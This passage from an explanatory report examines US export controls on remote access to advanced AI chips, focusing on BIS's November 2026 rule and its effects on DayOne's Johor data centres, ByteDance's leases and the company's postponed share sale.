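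BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So a neocloud could buy chips for a data centre in Johor and rent them to a customer in Beijing without a licence for the rental. The legal status of some earlier deployments may still be unsettled. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes BIS's current assertions about their status as "contestable".

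### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration tried to impose much broader controls on where the chips went. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Malaysia was in the middle tier, where each country could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, not counting chips for specially approved operators. Epoch AI's estimate for the second phase at Nusajaya alone is nearly twelve times that. Under the rule, Johor could hardly have grown as it did unless most of its operators had won special approval.

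The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. BIS issued guidance at the same time, warning suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that AI models trained on chips abroad for Chinese companies were intended for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. It also listed warning signs of smuggling. The guidance did not cover ordinary commercial training, so a neocloud renting chips to ByteDance for a chatbot could reasonably have concluded that it needed no licence.

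Two months later, on 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring anyone exporting or transhipping high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. This addresses smuggling out of Malaysia. A ByteDance engineer in Beijing who uses a chip in Johor doesn't need a permit, because the chip stays in Malaysia.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate must still approve it, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In June 2026, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily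 report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### What changed in November 2026

The administration then acted without waiting for Congress. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

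The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. The same applies if the customers are companies from Macau or from other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. A licence is also needed if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

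Under a separate requirement, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports.

A "significant" amount of computing means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 has about 15,800 units and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is around 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At about 2 kW per chip, 330 B200s need less than 1 MW. The 18 MW that Megaspeed's unit rented from DayOne could power about 27 times as many. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s at Nscale in Norway come to nearly seven times the threshold. Morrison Foerster warn that BIS will add up the chips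 at "linked" data centres that work as one, so a company might not be able to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster, though few tenants as large as DayOne's could stay under it in any case.

BIS made one large exception, for commercial recommender systems "such as those used by online retailers or social media companies". It reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The description closely fits TikTok and its shopping service.

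BIS (2026) announced the rule but attributed its text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to protect relations with China. It is therefore hard to predict how strictly BIS will enforce a rule it did not write.

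### Whether ByteDance's leases are affected

The rule does not forbid a Chinese company from signing a wholesale lease. Whether the arrangement complies depends on the chips in the data hall.

| What is in the hall | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's own ordinary servers | No AI-chip licence | No AI-chip licence |
| ByteDance's own advanced US chips | Licence to supply them | Licence to supply them |
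| A neocloud's advanced chips, which ByteDance uses for a chatbot | Generally no licence | Licence above the threshold |
| A neocloud's advanced chips, which ByteDance uses for recommendations | Generally no licence | Exempt from the remote-access licence, but new chips for Malaysia need one unless the neocloud is American |

If ByteDance mainly uses DayOne for video and online purchases, as The Information reported, the first and last rows probably account for much of that use, and most of what ByteDance already does there can continue. But the exception is for recommender systems, not for everything a social media company does. A model that generates videos or answers questions would presumably fall outside it, even if the results appear in TikTok.

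A cluster that does both kinds of work is harder to classify. The exception depends on a distinction that DayOne cannot observe, so DayOne would have to rely on what ByteDance tells it or demand access to ByteDance's records.

It is also uncertain whether DayOne itself would ever need a licence. It provides no computing to a tenant that runs its own servers. But BIS says the owner and the operator of a data centre may need a licence when the centre's use changes, and the rule covers "indirect" as well as direct access. A cautious landlord would want legal advice before February. DayOne buys no chips, so future export restrictions would do it little direct harm, but they could hurt it badly if they made it harder for Oracle and other tenants to bring chips into its buildings.

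The greater effect may be on halls that are still empty. ByteDance was probably paying for a little over half of its 838 MW in June 2026. It can freely fill the rest with ordinary servers, but advanced American chips for its own use will need a licence whether they go to Malaysia, Thailand or Finland. A foreign neocloud could no longer avoid the licence requirement in Malaysia or Thailand by buying the chips itself.

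### The case for tighter rules

Gottheimer said that China should not be able to dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", IANS reported. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had exploited dangerous loopholes for years. BIS adds the military argument that a model trained on rented chips could help with cyberattacks or weapons design just as well as one trained on chips in China.

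The argument is sound on access, because a rented chip does the same calculations as an owned one. Several large deals also show that Chinese companies were renting on a scale that makes the import ban look rather weak. ByteDance reportedly had access to 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced ByteDance's Norwegian deal to a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. Tencent, another Chinese internet company, has reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $7 billion over five years for roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips in Southeast Asia (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*).

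Oracle is DayOne's second-largest customer, so some of Tencent's chips could be in DayOne's buildings, though no report places them there. They could not all have been there in the summer, because 100,000 chips at 2 kW each would need about 200 MW, and Oracle's share of DayOne's revenue suggests it was paying for about 100 MW in June. The deal shows that an American company can be the intermediary. Oracle's nationality exempts it from the new licence for Malaysia, but not from the licence for serving Chinese companies.

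DayOne's own tenancies support this argument less well than the other deals do. The best evidence among them is the tenancy of Speedmatrix, whose parent, Megaspeed, served Chinese customers. ByteDance's far larger tenancy is good evidence that a Chinese company can obtain hundreds of megawatts of computing capacity abroad, but it provides little evidence that ByteDance uses that capacity to train frontier models.

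Supporters of tighter rules also doubt that data centres will police their customers unless the law requires it, and DayOne's record helps their case. The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. DayOne kept Megaspeed's unit as a tenant until the US government blacklisted it 17 months later. DayOne may not have known about Nvidia's decision, but that would show another weakness of relying on landlords, who can see the racks but may not know what the chip seller knows.

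In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued instead for controlling digital access. They considered this more precise than controlling sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend it at any time. A neocloud can do this because it controls the chips, but under a wholesale lease DayOne could only cut off the electricity or evict the tenant. DayOne would also have little to include in the voluntary reports in the Cloud Security Act.

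### The case against them

Opponents point out that a chip in Johor stays outside China under a foreign owner, who can switch it off. This is a good argument when the chips are rented from a neocloud, and Egan and Heim's point about suspending access supports it. It does not apply to servers that ByteDance owns, even in a building that belongs to a Singaporean company. A neocloud's control is also of little use if the neocloud does not know who the user is, so the new rule requires checks on customers' direct and indirect owners.

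Another objection is that much of the computing serves consumers. BIS has largely conceded this by exempting recommender systems. The objection looks strong at DayOne because the reported uses of ByteDance's capacity fall mostly within that exemption. It would be weaker if ByteDance moved a chatbot or a video generator into the same data halls, which a 15-year lease for megawatts of capacity would not prevent.

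Nvidia has mostly objected to the controls on competitive grounds. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the controls on China a failure because they had lost Nvidia customers and encouraged Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. By the same argument, ByteDance would buy Chinese chips for Johor if it could not get Nvidia's. It could do that without moving, since tenants choose their own servers and DayOne would collect the same rent, but there are no reports that it has. BIS replied that China could not make enough chips. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though output may well have grown since. BIS had also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US rules, which would make them a risky choice for a data centre that depends on American banks.

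Nvidia had meanwhile begun to restrict its own customers. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nscale would have failed this test, because nearly three-quarters of its 2025 sales came from ByteDance. DayOne would have failed too, but it does not buy chips, and the threshold does not appear to apply to landlords. A limit based on share of revenue is also crude, because a very large cloud company could pass while renting more chips to Chinese customers than Nscale owns.

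Malaysian officials have tried to keep the investment while showing Washington that they oppose smuggling. When the ministry introduced its permits in 2025, it said it would not tolerate attempts to get around export controls and threatened violators with legal action. This evidently did not satisfy the US government, which put Malaysia on its list of riskier countries 16 months later. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. Malaysia therefore faces pressure over remote use by Chinese tenants, which its own permit rule does not address.

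### How far DayOne features in the dispute

Politicians have argued mainly about China, cloud computing and Megaspeed. Neither Moolenaar's statement on the November rule nor the BIS announcement names DayOne or ByteDance. The Associated Press linked the rule to Megaspeed's use of data centres in Southeast Asia, "including facilities in Malaysia", but did not name a landlord.

Press reports have linked DayOne to the dispute, most directly Bloomberg's report that DayOne was dropping Megaspeed's unit. The report also mentioned ByteDance and Alibaba as sources of the demand behind Southeast Asia's data-centre boom, but that remark was about the region and is not evidence about what either company does at DayOne.

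Statements about "Johor" are similarly imprecise. DayOne told investors that it had about 33% of the data-centre market in Singapore, Johor and Batam, measured by bookings, according to 王涵's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了*, an account of the prospectus from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. DayOne is large enough to be relevant to a dispute about Johor, but other operators hold most of the region's booked capacity, so a claim that Chinese companies train models in Johor could be true without involving DayOne.

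### Lenders and the postponed share sale

Banks kept lending to DayOne after its prospectus revealed how much it depended on one customer. Nine days after the filing, DayOne announced the loan that doubled its Malaysian financing to $7.2 billion. On 5 November, it obtained another HK$1.86 billion (about $237 million) for its site in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China. Banks negotiate such loans over months, so the timing is weak evidence of how they reacted to the prospectus.

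Both loans came before the November rule and the blacklisting of Megaspeed. Since then DayOne has had to reassure its lenders about Speedmatrix, but Bloomberg's sources do not say that the banks demanded the termination, or that they tightened DayOne's loan terms as Bridge's lenders did.

ByteDance matters far more to those lenders than Speedmatrix does. Take-or-pay terms should keep ByteDance paying rent even if it cannot get the chips it wants, unless the lease excuses a tenant whose plans become illegal. DayOne's leases are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they include such a clause. New bookings are at greater risk, because a Chinese company that doubts it can get a chip licence has less reason to lease another hall.

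In October, before the November rule, DayOne was reportedly considering delaying or shrinking the share sale, which could have valued the company at about $20 billion. On 10 November, 杨 (2026), in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, described the market for new listings of AI infrastructure companies as under pressure. Bloomberg's sources said in December that the sale was on hold and named the links to Megaspeed as an obstacle to reviving it. None of these accounts attributes the delay to the reports about ByteDance.
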